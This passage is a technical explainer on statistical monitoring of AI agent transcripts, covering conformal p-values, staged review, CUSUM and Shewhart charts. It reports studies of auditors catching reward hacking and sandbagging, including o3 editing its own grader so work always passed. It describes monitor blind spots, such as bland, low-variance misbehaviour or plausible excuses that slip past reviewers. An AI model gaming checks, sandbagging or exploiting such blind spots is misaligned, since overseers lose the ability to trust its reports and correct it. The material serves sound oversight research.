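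This guarantee is only marginal, meaning that it holds on average over possible calibration sets. Calibration-conditional p-values strengthen it. Once the calibration set is fixed, the p-values of independent new transcripts are independent of each other. With probability at least 1 − δ, the procedure then keeps the false discovery rate at or below q for the calibration set the overseer actually has.

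### Fisher's combination test

Sometimes an overseer wants to know whether anything is wrong in a batch, without needing to know where. A hundred slightly odd transcripts might be worrying together even if none of them is worth an alarm alone. Ronald Fisher's combination test adds up the evidence from all m p-values:

F = −2 (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₘ).

If all the transcripts are benign and the p-values are independent and uniform, F follows a chi-square distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. For the ten p-values above, F is 48.5. The 5% limit for 20 degrees of freedom is 31.4, so the test would report a problem somewhere in the batch.

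With conformal p-values from one calibration set, this test can raise far too many false alarms. The correlation between any two p-values is tiny, but a batch of m transcripts has about m²/2 pairs, and the correlations add up. The same correlation of 1/(n + 2) applies to the logarithms, so the variance of F is larger than the test assumes by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)/(n + 2).

With three times as many test transcripts as calibration transcripts, this factor is about 4, so the standard deviation of F is twice what the test assumes. For large batches, F is roughly normal, and the test sets its 5% limit at 1.645 assumed standard deviations above the average. That is only 0.82 true standard deviations, so F exceeds the limit 20.5% of the time instead of the nominal 5%.

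The error approaches 50% as the batch grows. With a batch of a million test transcripts and a calibration set of 10,000, it would be about 43%. Keeping it below 6% takes a calibration set more than eight times the size of the batch.

These rates are averages over calibration sets, and the rate for an individual overseer can be much higher. By Bates and colleagues' formula for the three-to-one case, about one overseer in six would have a calibration set that leads the test to report a problem in more than half of all benign batches. Raising the limit to allow for the extra variance brings the average rate back to 5%, but the test then requires stronger evidence to detect a problem.

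### When the procedure flags nothing

A conformal p-value can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), but the Benjamini-Hochberg cutoffs can be much smaller than that. For the million daily transcripts, with q = 10% and 9,999 calibration transcripts, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0001. The cutoff qk/m doesn't reach 0.0001 until k is 1,000, so at least 1,000 transcripts need very low p-values before the procedure can flag any.

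Now suppose the score is perfect, so all 100 misbehaving transcripts score higher than every benign one. They all get p = 0.0001, but so do about 100 benign transcripts, because one benign transcript in 10,000 outscores the whole calibration set by chance. The cutoff for these 200 transcripts is 0.00002, which is smaller than their p-value, so the procedure flags nothing. Its false discovery rate is zero, which meets the guarantee, but its recall is also zero.

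The overseer needs a larger calibration set. If K misbehaving transcripts outrank the entire set, the procedure can typically flag them only if

n + 1 ≥ m(1 − q)/(qK).

This requires about 90,000 calibration transcripts for the perfect score and 200,000 for a score that puts only 45 of the 100 at the top. Calibration-conditional p-values require even more.

Splitting the day into smaller batches does not solve this problem. With batches of 1,000, the first cutoff is 0.0001, so a single transcript that outranks the calibration set is enough for an alarm. About 100 benign transcripts a day would do so, along with at most 100 misbehaving ones, so at least half of the day's alarms would be false. The false discovery rate in each batch would still be at most 10%, because it is an average in which batches without alarms count as zero, and most batches would raise none. An overseer who wants 90%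 of all alarms to be real has to apply the procedure to the same batch that reviewers work through.

### What reviewers face in practice

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested language models as auditors of other models' work. The auditors were GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to label the transcripts under the study's prompt. The auditors looked for reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a better score, and sandbagging, in which it deliberately does badly to hide its abilities. In one case that every auditor caught, OpenAI's o3 had edited the function that graded its work so that the work always passed.

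With false alarms on 5% of benign transcripts, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, which evidently covers the same study, reports that GPT-5 caught 98% of the reward hacking and that there were 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches.

That ratio also depends on how common misbehavior is. An auditor with 98% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate would produce it if about one transcript in 30 contained misbehavior. If only one in 10,000 did, the same auditor would raise about 510 false alarms for each real catch.

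The transcripts came from MALT, a dataset built from agents' work on software and research tasks by METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. People reviewed 2,690 of its transcripts and found 1,676 with problem behavior and 1,014 without. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the benign transcripts produce about 51 false alarms. If an auditor also caught 85% of the transcripts with problem behavior, about 97% of its alarms would be correct. That figure does not predict how often alarms would be correct in real use, because METR warns that the frequencies in MALT are not base rates. METR also had to prompt a model to produce the sandbagging, and the results are often obvious. The benign sample is too small to test a very strict alarm, since 0.1% of 1,014 transcripts is about one transcript.

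Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors aren't yet feasible where an overseer must catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehavior is. The second task is easier because the overseer can subtract the expected false alarms. If an auditor flags a share f of all transcripts,

π = (f − α)/(r − α).

With α = 5%, r = 98% and f = 8%, the estimate is 3.2%. Calculating it requires knowing the recall r, which takes labelled examples of misbehavior. The estimate also becomes unreliable when misbehavior is rare. At a base rate of one in 10,000, the auditor would flag 5.009% of transcripts, and an error of a hundredth of a percentage point in α would be as large as the base rate itself.

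*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models on 3,010 samples, half of them benign. Across most models, a lower miss rate (one minus recall) came with a higher false-alarm rate, and open-source models consistently missed more than proprietary ones. Each benign sample answers the same request as a misbehaving one, so a monitor can't do well just by recognizing risky requests. But the even split makes alarms look more reliable than they would be if misbehavior were rare. A monitor with a miss rate and a false-alarm rate of 10% each would be right in 90% of its alarms on these samples, but in fewer than one in 1,000 if only one sample in 10,000 were misbehavior.

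Many studies summarize a monitor's performance with AUROC, the probability that a random misbehaving transcript scores higher than a random benign one. *RH-Detect* (2026), which combines reward-hacking examples from eleven public datasets, reports AUROCs from 0.817 to 0.962 for off-the-shelf language models on its main test. These values are hard to translate into a reviewer's workload. Suppose 92% of misbehaving transcripts score above every benign one and the rest are indistinguishable from benign ones. The AUROC is 0.96, and an alarm can catch 92% of the misbehavior with no false alarms. If instead every misbehaving transcript scores higher than exactly 96% of benign ones, the AUROC is also 0.96, but an alarm with a 1% false-alarm rate catches none of the misbehavior.

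The false-alarm rate can also depend on how often the agent fails. An agent that tries hard, fails and reports a poor result may look much like one that cheated. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) therefore measures false alarms separately for honest failures and honest successes. Its main criterion for a monitor allows alarms on up to 20% of honest failures. If a monitor flagged 20% of honest failures and 1% of honest successes, its overall false-alarm rate would be about 2% for an agent that fails one task in twenty, and 10.5% for an agent that fails half of them.

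Checking an alarm can be much more expensive than paying someone for five minutes of work. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, METR (2026) investigated about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. According to Hall and Thompson, METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis, or about $300 per transcript. At that price, a company with 10,000 alarms a day would spend about $3 million a day checking them. Most transcripts are far shorter, but the agents that overseers worry about most may also produce the longest ones.

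### Staged review

Overseers can reduce the work of review by running an alarm that needs little compute on every transcript and a more demanding check only on the transcripts it flags. If the first stage flags a share α₁ of benign transcripts and the second stage flags a share α₂ of the benign ones it receives, the overall false-alarm rate is α₁α₂. Overall recall is likewise the product of the two stages' recall rates. Suppose the alarm from the start of this section passes the 10,044 transcripts it flags each day to a language model that flags 1% of the benign ones and 90% of the misbehaving ones. People then receive about 100 false alarms and 40 real cases a day, so more than a quarter of their alarms are real.

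The second stage can't recover anything the first one missed, so the first threshold should be fairly low. With the normally distributed scores used earlier, flagging 10% of benign transcripts in the first stage instead of 1% raises that stage's recall from 45% to 82%. The language model then has to read about 100,000 transcripts a day instead of 10,000.

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) tested this trade-off on a set of safe and unsafe agent transcripts. A set of rules, the gate, decided when a language model should audit the agent's actions:

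| Method | Recall | False-alarm rate | Tokens per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language-model audit without a gate | 81.5% | 11.8% | 47,800 |
| With an untuned gate | 37.0% | 13.2% | 34,000 |
| With a tuned gate | 72.8% | 5.9% | 14,600 |

The tuned version used less than a third of the tokens, halved the false alarms and lost about nine percentage points of recall. The untuned gate lost more than half of the recall and saved far fewer tokens. Another language model tuned the gate and the audit prompt together, so some of the improvement may have come from the prompt. An overseer with only benign transcripts couldn't measure how much recall their gate had lost.

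Google sells a staged system of this kind, Agent Anomaly Detection, which was in private preview in September 2026. *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a light first pass over all traffic, followed by a language model that examines unusual sessions, such as one in which an agent repeatedly calls its inventory tool until it has retrieved the whole catalog, without breaking any explicit rule. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* adds a third layer, which inspects single tool calls. According to the overview, the first layer uses statistical and small machine-learning models to thin out "baseline traffic". The overview does not specify which sessions make up the baseline, how many sessions the models need or how often they flag normal ones.

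Each finding comes with a confidence score from 0 to 1, which Google Cloud defines as the likelihood that the session contains a true anomaly. That likelihood depends on the base rate, so scores should be lower for a customer whose agents rarely misbehave than for one whose agents often do. Google also plans to let customers write their own detectors and test them on past traffic.

Overseers who build their own system should calibrate the second stage on benign transcripts that set off the first. These are stranger than average, and a language model used as the second stage may flag them for the same reasons the first stage did. If the second stage flags 1% of all benign transcripts but 20% of those it receives, people get 2,000 false alarms a day instead of 100. Collecting 999 benign transcripts that set off a first stage with a 1% false alarm rate requires running it on about 99,900 benign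 transcripts.

The second-stage check can also miss misbehavior. Hall and Thompson report that in the Hugging Face investigation, METR found that its AI reviewer often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. An agent with a plausible excuse might therefore get past the second stage even after the first had flagged it.

When misbehavior is rare, reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts is a poor way to find what the first stage missed. Of the company's million daily transcripts, the 1% alarm leaves about 990,000 unflagged, and 55 of those contain misbehavior. A reviewer picking from them at random would have to read about 18,000, on average, to find one of the 55.

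## Shewhart and CUSUM control charts

An alarm that scores each transcript separately doesn't use the order in which they arrive, which makes small, lasting changes in behavior hard to detect. Suppose a software update makes an agent slightly more willing to take shortcuts, which raises every transcript's anomaly score by one standard deviation. If benign scores are normally distributed, an alarm with a 1% false-alarm rate will flag only about 9% of transcripts after the update, and none of those will look very different from an ordinary false alarm. But the average of the next 100 scores will be about one standard deviation above normal, and chance alone rarely moves such an average by more than 0.2 standard deviations.

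*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes this as asking whether the system's behavior has changed, rather than whether a given answer is good. The overseer scores each interaction, updates a running statistic, and raises an alarm the first time the statistic passes a limit. Benign data are enough to set the limit, because it is chosen to control false alarms, which by definition occur while behavior is unchanged.

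An overseer who knows that behavior has changed still doesn't know which transcripts to worry about or whether the change is harmful. A large new customer could cause the same alarm as a model that has started cutting corners. Misbehavior that was already common when the overseer collected the benign data causes no change. A single incident, such as the false murder tip, barely affects a statistic that summarizes thousands of transcripts.

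### Shewhart's chart and the average run length

Shewhart's control chart uses only two numbers from normal operation. The overseer first scores a set of benign transcripts and computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their scores (Phase I). They then plot each new score and raise an alarm if it is below μ − 3σ or above μ + 3σ (Phase II).

A normally distributed score falls outside these limits with probability p = 0.0027. Let L be the expected number of observations until the chart signals, counting the one that triggers the signal. The chart always uses one observation. With probability p it signals there, and with probability 1 − p the wait starts again from the beginning, so

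L = 1 + (1 − p)L, which gives L = 1/p = 1/0.0027 ≈ 370.

Statisticians call L the average run length. L should be long when nothing has changed, because every signal is then a false alarm. After a change, L is the average delay before the chart signals, so it should be short. If the mean rises by one standard deviation, the upper limit is two standard deviations above the new mean. Each score then falls outside the limits with probability 0.0228, so the average delay is 1/0.0228, or about 44 observations.

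A chart with an average run length of 370 observations usually gives its first false signal sooner than that. About one chart in ten does so within the first 39 observations, and about half do so within 257. Because run length is counted in observations, a chart that plots every transcript from an agent producing 1,000 a day would give two or three false signals a day on average.

The overseer can also plot averages of small groups of observations. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from an online textbook on quality control, gives the delay for groups of five. After a shift of one standard deviation, the chart signals after about 4.5 groups, or 22 observations, which is half the delay for single observations. For a shift of three standard deviations, grouping lengthens the delay, because a chart of single observations signals after two on average, while a chart of groups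 can't signal before the fifth.

### Skewed scores and short baselines

The figure of 370 assumes that benign scores are normally distributed, and anomaly scores often aren't. Suppose benign scores instead follow an exponential distribution, which has many low values and a long upper tail, with mean and standard deviation both equal to 1. The upper limit is then 4, and a benign score exceeds it with probability e⁻⁴, or 1.8%. The chart gives a false signal every 55 transcripts on average, almost seven times as often as intended. The lower limit is −2, which no score can reach, so a fall in the scores would never trigger a signal.

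With other distributions, the chart may never signal. If a language model's suspicion ratings are spread evenly between 0 and 100, their mean is 50 and their standard deviation is 29, so the upper limit is about 137. An agent would stay inside the limits even if every one of its transcripts were rated 100.

Averages are closer to normally distributed than single scores are. With averages of 25 exponential scores, the chart gives a false signal about once every 220 groups, which is much closer to the 370 expected for normal data. But the overseer has to wait for 25 transcripts before plotting each point.

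Limits based on few transcripts cause more false signals even when the scores are normal. With 30 benign transcripts, the average false-alarm rate over possible Phase I samples is about 0.62% instead of 0.27%. But about one in twenty overseers underestimates the standard deviation by at least 22%. Even if their mean is exactly right, their limits are at most 2.34 true standard deviations from it, and the chart gives a false signal at least once every 52 transcripts on average.

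Setting the limit at a quantile of the benign scores requires no assumption about the shape of their distribution. With 9,999 benign transcripts, an overseer who wants a false-alarm rate of 0.27% can use the 27th-highest score as the upper limit. This is the conformal threshold from earlier, and its false-alarm rate averages at most 0.27% if the transcripts are exchangeable. If they are also independent, nine in ten overseers who set the limit this way will get an average run length between about 277 and 525 transcripts.

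The quantile method needs more data, however. A false-alarm rate of 0.27% requires at least 370 benign transcripts, so an overseer with only 30 can't use the method at that rate. They can assume a distribution and risk being wrong about it, accept a higher false-alarm rate, or wait until they have more transcripts.

### The CUSUM recursion

A Shewhart chart decides from one point at a time, a limitation that *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) also notes in proposing such charts for medical AI. Ten scores in a row at two standard deviations above the mean would not trigger it. The statistician E. S. Page proposed a chart in 1954 that adds up small deviations instead. It is called CUSUM, for cumulative sum. With scores measured in standard deviations, the version that watches for an increase is

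C(t) = max(0, C(t−1) + x(t) − μ − k), starting from C(0) = 0,

and the chart signals when C(t) is greater than h.

The overseer subtracts a constant allowance, k, from every score. While nothing has changed, the sum falls by k per step on average, so it keeps returning to zero and random variation in benign scores doesn't accumulate. If the mean rises by δ, the sum climbs by δ − k per step on average. The usual choice is k = δ/2, where δ is the smallest shift the overseer wants to detect quickly. To detect a rise of one standard deviation, they would use k = 0.5. After such a rise, the sum climbs by about 0.5 per transcript and takes about ten transcripts to reach a limit of h = 5.

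As the limit h rises, the average number of observations between false signals grows roughly exponentially, but the detection delay grows only linearly. A common setting is k = 0.5 and h = 5, which gives a false signal about every 930 observations if the overseer watches only for increases. An overseer who has 1,000 transcripts a day and will accept one false signal a month, or one in 30,000 transcripts, needs to raise h only to about 8.5, by a standard approximation. The delay after a shift of one standard deviation then rises from about 10 transcripts to 17. A Shewhart chart with the same rate of false signals needs an upper limit almost four standard deviations above the mean, and takes about 710 transcripts to detect the same shift.

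*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent way to compute the chart. To get C(t), the overseer adds up all the values x(t) − μ − k without resetting the total, then subtracts the lowest total so far, including the initial zero. Machine-learning researchers usually call this version the Page-Hinkley test, and they often replace the fixed mean μ with the average of all scores so far, so the baseline moves with the behavior it is supposed to check.

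The overseer has to estimate μ carefully, because an error in it enters the sum at every step. If the estimate comes from 100 benign transcripts, about one overseer in 44 gets a mean at least 0.2 standard deviations too low. An error of 0.2 standard deviations cuts the average run length of the k = 0.5, h = 5 chart from about 930 to about 200. For a Shewhart chart with only an upper limit at three standard deviations, the same error cuts it from 741 to about 390. If the estimate is too low by more than k, the sum climbs until it gives a false signal, even though nothing has changed.

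Repeated runs of the same task can also cause false signals. Suppose an agent runs every task ten times in a row and all ten runs get the same score. A benign task that scores just over one standard deviation above the mean adds more than 0.5 to the sum ten times, which takes the sum from zero past h = 5. About 16% of tasks score that high, so the chart gives a false signal at least once every six or seven tasks on average. The overseer can prevent this by charting one number per task.

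### Where the recursion comes from

The CUSUM formula may look like a rule of thumb, but it follows from comparing two explanations of the data. Let f₀ be the distribution of scores before a change and f₁ the distribution after it. The likelihood ratio f₁(x)/f₀(x) measures how much better the new distribution explains a score x than the old one does. Write ℓ(x) for its logarithm. If the scores are independent, the evidence that a change happened at time s, given the scores up to time t, is

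ℓ(x(s)) + ℓ(x(s+1)) + … + ℓ(x(t)).

The overseer doesn't know s, so they use the value that makes this sum largest. Let W(t) be that largest sum, or zero if every sum is negative. Every sum that ends at time t includes ℓ(x(t)). What remains is either nothing, if the change happened at t itself, or a sum that ends at t − 1, and the best of these options is W(t−1). So

W(t) = max(0, W(t−1) + ℓ(x(t))).

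For normal scores with standard deviation 1 whose mean rises from μ to μ + δ,

ℓ(x) = δ(x − μ − δ/2).

Dividing by δ gives the CUSUM recursion with k = δ/2, which is why the allowance is half the shift. With δ = 1 and h = 5, the chart signals when, for some past moment, the scores since then are more than e⁵ (about 148) times as likely if the mean rose by one standard deviation at that moment than if nothing changed. Over a long period, the chance of a false signal is much higher than 1 in 148, because the overseer checks after every score and always picks the most suspicious starting point.

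The derivation also shows how to build a chart for other kinds of change. In the earlier example of an agent that writes bland, typical text, misbehavior left the mean score unchanged but halved the standard deviation from 1 to 0.5. The ordinary CUSUM would practically never signal this change. When the mean is 0, the likelihood ratio gives ℓ(x) = 0.69 − 1.5x², so the sum rises with every score close to the mean and falls with every score far from it. After the change, the sum rises by an average of about 0.32 per transcript. But the overseer would only know to use this formula if they suspected in advance that misbehavior would look bland.

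### What the optimality theorem requires

No other rule has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM for the same average run length, under certain conditions. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, recount how this result came about. Shewhart and Page wanted charts that were easy to use and worked well, and they didn't try to prove that theirs were the best possible. Gary Lorden gave a precise definition of "best" in 1971. Let T be the time of the alarm and n the time of the change. Lorden measured a rule by

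D(T) = the largest possible value of Eₙ[(T − n + 1)⁺ | x(1), …, x(n−1)],

where the expectation assumes a change at time n, and the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. "Largest possible" covers every time n at which the change could happen and every sequence of scores that could come before it. For CUSUM, the worst case is a change that comes when the sum is at zero, so that the chart has no head start. The aim is to make D(T) as small as possible among all rules whose average run length is at least some number γ when nothing changes.

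Lorden showed that CUSUM comes close to the best possible delay as γ grows. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that it is exactly optimal by this measure. Ya'acov Ritov published an alternative proof in 1990, which *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012) relies on. The theorem assumes that the scores are independent and come from one known distribution, f₀, before the change and another known distribution, f₁, after it.

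Benign transcripts can supply f₀, at least approximately, but they contain no information about f₁. An overseer who has never seen the misbehavior has to guess it. If they get only the size of the shift wrong, detection is somewhat slower. If the mean rises by a quarter of a standard deviation, the chart with k = 0.5 and h = 5 takes about 142 transcripts to signal, while a chart designed for that shift, with the same average run length on benign transcripts, takes about 82. The second chart is slower to detect a shift of one standard deviation, taking about 15 transcripts instead of 10. Guessing the wrong direction is much worse. If misbehavior lowers the scores, a chart that watches only for increases becomes even less likely to signal than it was on benign transcripts.

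Overseers often run a second sum for decreases so that the chart can detect a shift in either direction. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, this halves the average run length to 465. The two-sided chart also signals sooner when the spread of the scores widens, but it misses misbehavior that only narrows the spread, as bland text might, or that doesn't affect the scores at all.

### Both charts on the same series

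The textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* works through a simulated series of 15 observations. The first seven come from a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 5. For the other eight, the mean is about 56.5, a rise of 1.3 standard deviations. The table gives each observation in standard deviations from 50, and the upper CUSUM with k = 0.5.

| Observation | Standardized value | CUSUM |
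| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −1.96 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.24 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 2.14 | 2.13 |
| 5 | −0.95 | 0.67 |
| 6 | −0.03 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 (first after the change) | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 1.43 | 5.91 |
| 13 | 2.04 | 7.46 |
| 14 | 1.35 | 8.31 |
| 15 | 1.19 | 9.00 |

The Shewhart chart never signals, because every value is within three standard deviations of the mean. The most extreme value after the change is smaller than the value at observation 4, when nothing was wrong. The CUSUM is just below its limit of 5 at observation 11 and passes it at observation 12, the fifth after the change.

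All the later points on the Shewhart chart are above the center line. A common extra rule signals after eight points in a row on the same side, and here it would have signaled at observation 14. But eight benign scores in a row land on the same side of the mean about once every 255 observations, so adding this rule to the three-sigma limits more than doubles the number of false signals.

CUSUM isn't the fastest rule on every series, because the theorem concerns a worst-case average. The chapter also plots an exponentially weighted moving average, which gives each new observation a weight of 20% and shrinks the weight of older ones. With limits set to give the same average run length as the CUSUM, the moving average signals at observation 10, two observations earlier.

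When a CUSUM signals, the last time it was at zero roughly indicates when the change began. An overseer could use this to decide which transcripts to read first. In the example, the sum was last at zero at observation 1, which would date the change to observation 2, six observations too early. An overseer who started there would read six harmless transcripts before reaching the first relevant one.

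### Run lengths compared

The same chapter gives average run lengths for both charts when scores are normally distributed. The CUSUM chart detects shifts in both directions, with k = 0.5 and h = 5.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart chart | CUSUM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (all signals false) | 370.4 | 465.4 |
| 0.5 | 155.2 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
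| 5 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The CUSUM gives fewer false signals than the Shewhart chart and detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as quickly. The Shewhart chart is faster for shifts of three or more standard deviations, but only by about one observation.

The difference is bigger when misbehavior is flagrant but rare. Suppose one transcript in 100 scores three standard deviations higher than it otherwise would, and the rest stay the same. The overall mean rises by 0.03 standard deviations. A Shewhart chart signals on about half of these transcripts. A CUSUM at zero has only a 0.6% chance of signaling when one arrives, and the benign transcripts that follow soon bring the sum back down. Quality engineers often run both charts together for this reason. The combined rate of false signals is at most about one in 206 observations.

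An overseer who has just fixed a problem may want a more sensitive chart for a while, in case the fix didn't work. In 1982, James Lucas and Ronald Crosier suggested starting the sum at h/2 instead of zero. This shortens the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 observations to 6.4, while reducing the average run length without a shift only from 465 to 430. This head start would also suit the first hours after a model update, when a change in behavior is more likely than usual.

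### Choosing what to chart for a language model

An overseer can chart any number they can compute regularly. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes a CUSUM of how often clinicians disagree with an AI judge on audited cases, but warns that rising disagreement could come from the judge, the system it checks or a different mix of cases. The proposal builds on charts that doctors already use for surgical deaths. Researchers have also applied a related sequential test in retrospect to deaths among the patients of Harold Shipman, a British family doctor who murdered many of them. The surgical charts adjust for risk, so the death of a patient who was already very ill adds less to the sum than the death of a healthy one. For an AI agent, an overseer could similarly subtract the benign mean for each kind of task, so that a busy week of web browsing doesn't look like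 a change in the agent.

Fixed test questions rule out the last of these explanations. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asked two small models the same questions before and after fine-tuning them on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. Kaplan first compared two samples of answers from the same unchanged model to see how large a difference chance alone could produce. This step serves the same purpose as Phase I of a control chart. Any bias in the AI judge that rated the answers cancels out if it is the same before and after fine-tuning.

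One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, reasons before it answers. Its answers were indistinguishable from those of a copy trained only on correct advice, even when up to three quarters of its training examples were harmful. With reasoning switched off, it became steadily worse as the harmful share grew. A control chart of its normal answers would therefore have shown no change until someone shortened the reasoning, for example to save money.

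Kaplan also found that an overall score could hide a change in particular kinds of behavior, such as complying with harmful requests. An overseer can run a separate chart for each kind, but ten independent charts with an average run length of 465 would together give a false signal about every 47 observations.

### A CUSUM on reasoning traces

Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*, ran a CUSUM within single pieces of reasoning. They monitored a small model, in a standard and a compressed version, as it worked on 100 school mathematics problems. After each token, they computed a score a(t) between 0 and 1 that rose when the model repeated itself or became unusually uncertain. The running statistic was

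S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + log(1 + λ(a(t) − m))),

where m is the baseline and λ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much each score counts. When S passed its limit, a controller deleted the last stretch of text and had the model try again.

The initial value of m was 0.15, but the average score in healthy traces (correct and complete solutions) was 0.23, so the sum drifted upward on almost every trace and the alarm went off for 93% to 95% of them. The controller's interruptions turned several correct answers into wrong ones.

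They then set m to 0.41, the 90th percentile of token scores in healthy traces. On the compressed model, the alarm now caught 46% of the failing traces, but it also went off for about 20% of the others, compared with a nominal rate of 5%. The nominal rate comes from a lifetime false-alarm bound for a similar statistic that never resets to zero, so the bound doesn't cover the CUSUM, which does reset. The bound also requires the expected score at every token, given everything before it, to be at most m, and setting m to a percentile of the pooled token scores doesn't ensure this. In a healthy trace with a repetitive passage, the score can stay above 0.41 for many tokens in a row, and a CUSUM is designed to detect such sustained increases.

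An overseer could avoid this problem by calibrating on the highest value that S reaches in each benign trace, as with the highest step score in a transcript. With 99 benign traces, setting the alarm threshold at the fifth-highest of these values gives a false-alarm rate per trace of at most 5% on average.

The choice of score mattered too. Ettifouri and colleagues also tested a running sum of the difference between how surprising each token was and how surprising the model expected it to be. When a model is confidently stuck in a loop, both values are low, so the sum hardly changes. On artificial token streams, this monitor raised an alarm for 63% of healthy streams but only 42% of confident loops.

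In a follow-up, *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding*, Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026) compared each 64-token window only with reference windows from a similar position in the text. They chose a limit of 11.4, at which 3 of 62 healthy traces set off the alarm. That is a false alarm rate close to 5%, but with so few traces the true rate could be from about 1% to 13%.

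For a harder set of problems, the limit had to rise to 47.7 to keep alarms near 5% on the 299 traces used for calibration. The alarm then went off for only 4.6% of test traces, although the model got about five in six test problems wrong. The model was no better prepared for the calibration problems, so most of those traces had probably failed too, which would mean the limit was set using mostly failures as examples of normal behavior.

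### Limits moved from one model to another

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested whether CUSUM and four other detectors could warn that a conversation was going wrong. Three models had to track things like a budget or the stock in several warehouses over 100-turn dialogues, and answer a question about them at every turn. Some dialogues stayed equally difficult throughout and served as the examples of normal operation. Others became harder or easier at set points.

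In the normal dialogues, accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions got no harder. The decline began at the first turn, so there was no stable period from which to take a baseline. For most configurations, no control limit on accuracy kept false alarms within 5%.

Other measures hardly changed, or moved in a reassuring direction. Over the dialogue, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, while a score for the similarity of its repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The model had settled on a wrong account of the situation and kept repeating it. A chart designed to detect a drop in similarity would not have raised an alarm.

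Şenol then replaced the conversation history with a correct summary of the current state, which kept accuracy high, so the planned changes in difficulty were the only changes left to detect. Şenol applied the rules developed on GPT-4o-mini to two other models without adjusting them. On Llama-3 70B, a CUSUM on accuracy detected 6 of 18 changed dialogues. A simpler rule based on the coherence of the reasoning signaled in 11 of them, but also in 6 of the 12 unchanged dialogues. On Gemma 3 12B, the CUSUM detected 1 of 18 changed dialogues, and the coherence rule signaled in 16 of them and in 3 of the 12 unchanged ones.

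Some of these misses occurred because the monitor couldn't signal before turn 40, although some dialogues changed at turn 34. A later version took its baseline from each dialogue's first 30 turns and so could signal earlier. With limits set on GPT-4o-mini, it gave no false signals in that model's 12 unchanged dialogues but gave 3 in Llama's. An overseer who replaces the model behind an agent should therefore expect to collect new benign transcripts and set the limits again.

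A single conversation also contains little evidence. Suppose an overseer averages right and wrong answers over the last W turns of m conversations. To detect a fall in accuracy from p₀ to p₁ = p₀ − d with probability β, at a false-alarm rate of α for one look at the average, they need roughly

d ≥ (z₁₋α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / √(mW),

where z_q is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability q. With p₀ = 80%, W = 20, α = 5% and β = 80%, the smallest detectable drop is 24 percentage points for one conversation, 10 points for six and 5 points for 18. Spreading the 5% over the 67 turns from 34 to 100 raises these figures to 38, 15 and 9 points. The planned changes in difficulty lowered accuracy by only 10 to 30 points, so a single conversation was usually too short to reveal them.

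Pooling conversations helps detection but leaves fewer benign streams for checking the false-alarm rate. When Şenol combined six dialogues into each stream, a CUSUM on accuracy detected all three kinds of planned change in both Llama and Gemma. But the 12 unchanged dialogues for each model then made only two streams. With no false signals in two benign streams, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate per stream is 78%, by the calculation used earlier for the smallest calibration set. With none in 12 streams, the bound is 22%. Lowering it to 5% takes 59 streams without a false signal, or 354 dialogues at six per stream.

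## Conformal martingales: alarms that stay valid over unlimited time

A control chart with a finite average run length eventually raises a false alarm. If a CUSUM with an average run length of 30,000 transcripts monitors an agent that produces 1,000 a day, its chance of getting through a year without a false alarm is about one in 200,000. False alarms are acceptable if someone investigates each one and restarts the chart, but not if an alarm shuts the agent down. In that case the overseer may want an alarm with at most a 1% chance of ever going off while behavior stays the same. Conformal martingales, which Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2003, make this possible by accumulating evidence from a stream of conformal p-values.

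### Betting against normal behavior

The test works like a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each transcript's p-value before it arrives. Each bet is a function f that is never negative and averages 1 over the interval from 0 to 1, and a p-value of p multiplies the gambler's wealth by f(p). As long as behavior is unchanged and the p-values are independent and uniform, every bet is fair, meaning that the gambler's expected wealth after the next transcript equals their current wealth, however they use past p-values to choose the bet. Statisticians call a process with this property a martingale, and a test martingale if it also starts at 1 and never goes below zero. Fair bets are unlikely to produce great wealth, so great wealth is evidence that behavior has changed.

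Jean Ville showed in 1939 how unlikely it is. If M(t) is a test martingale, then

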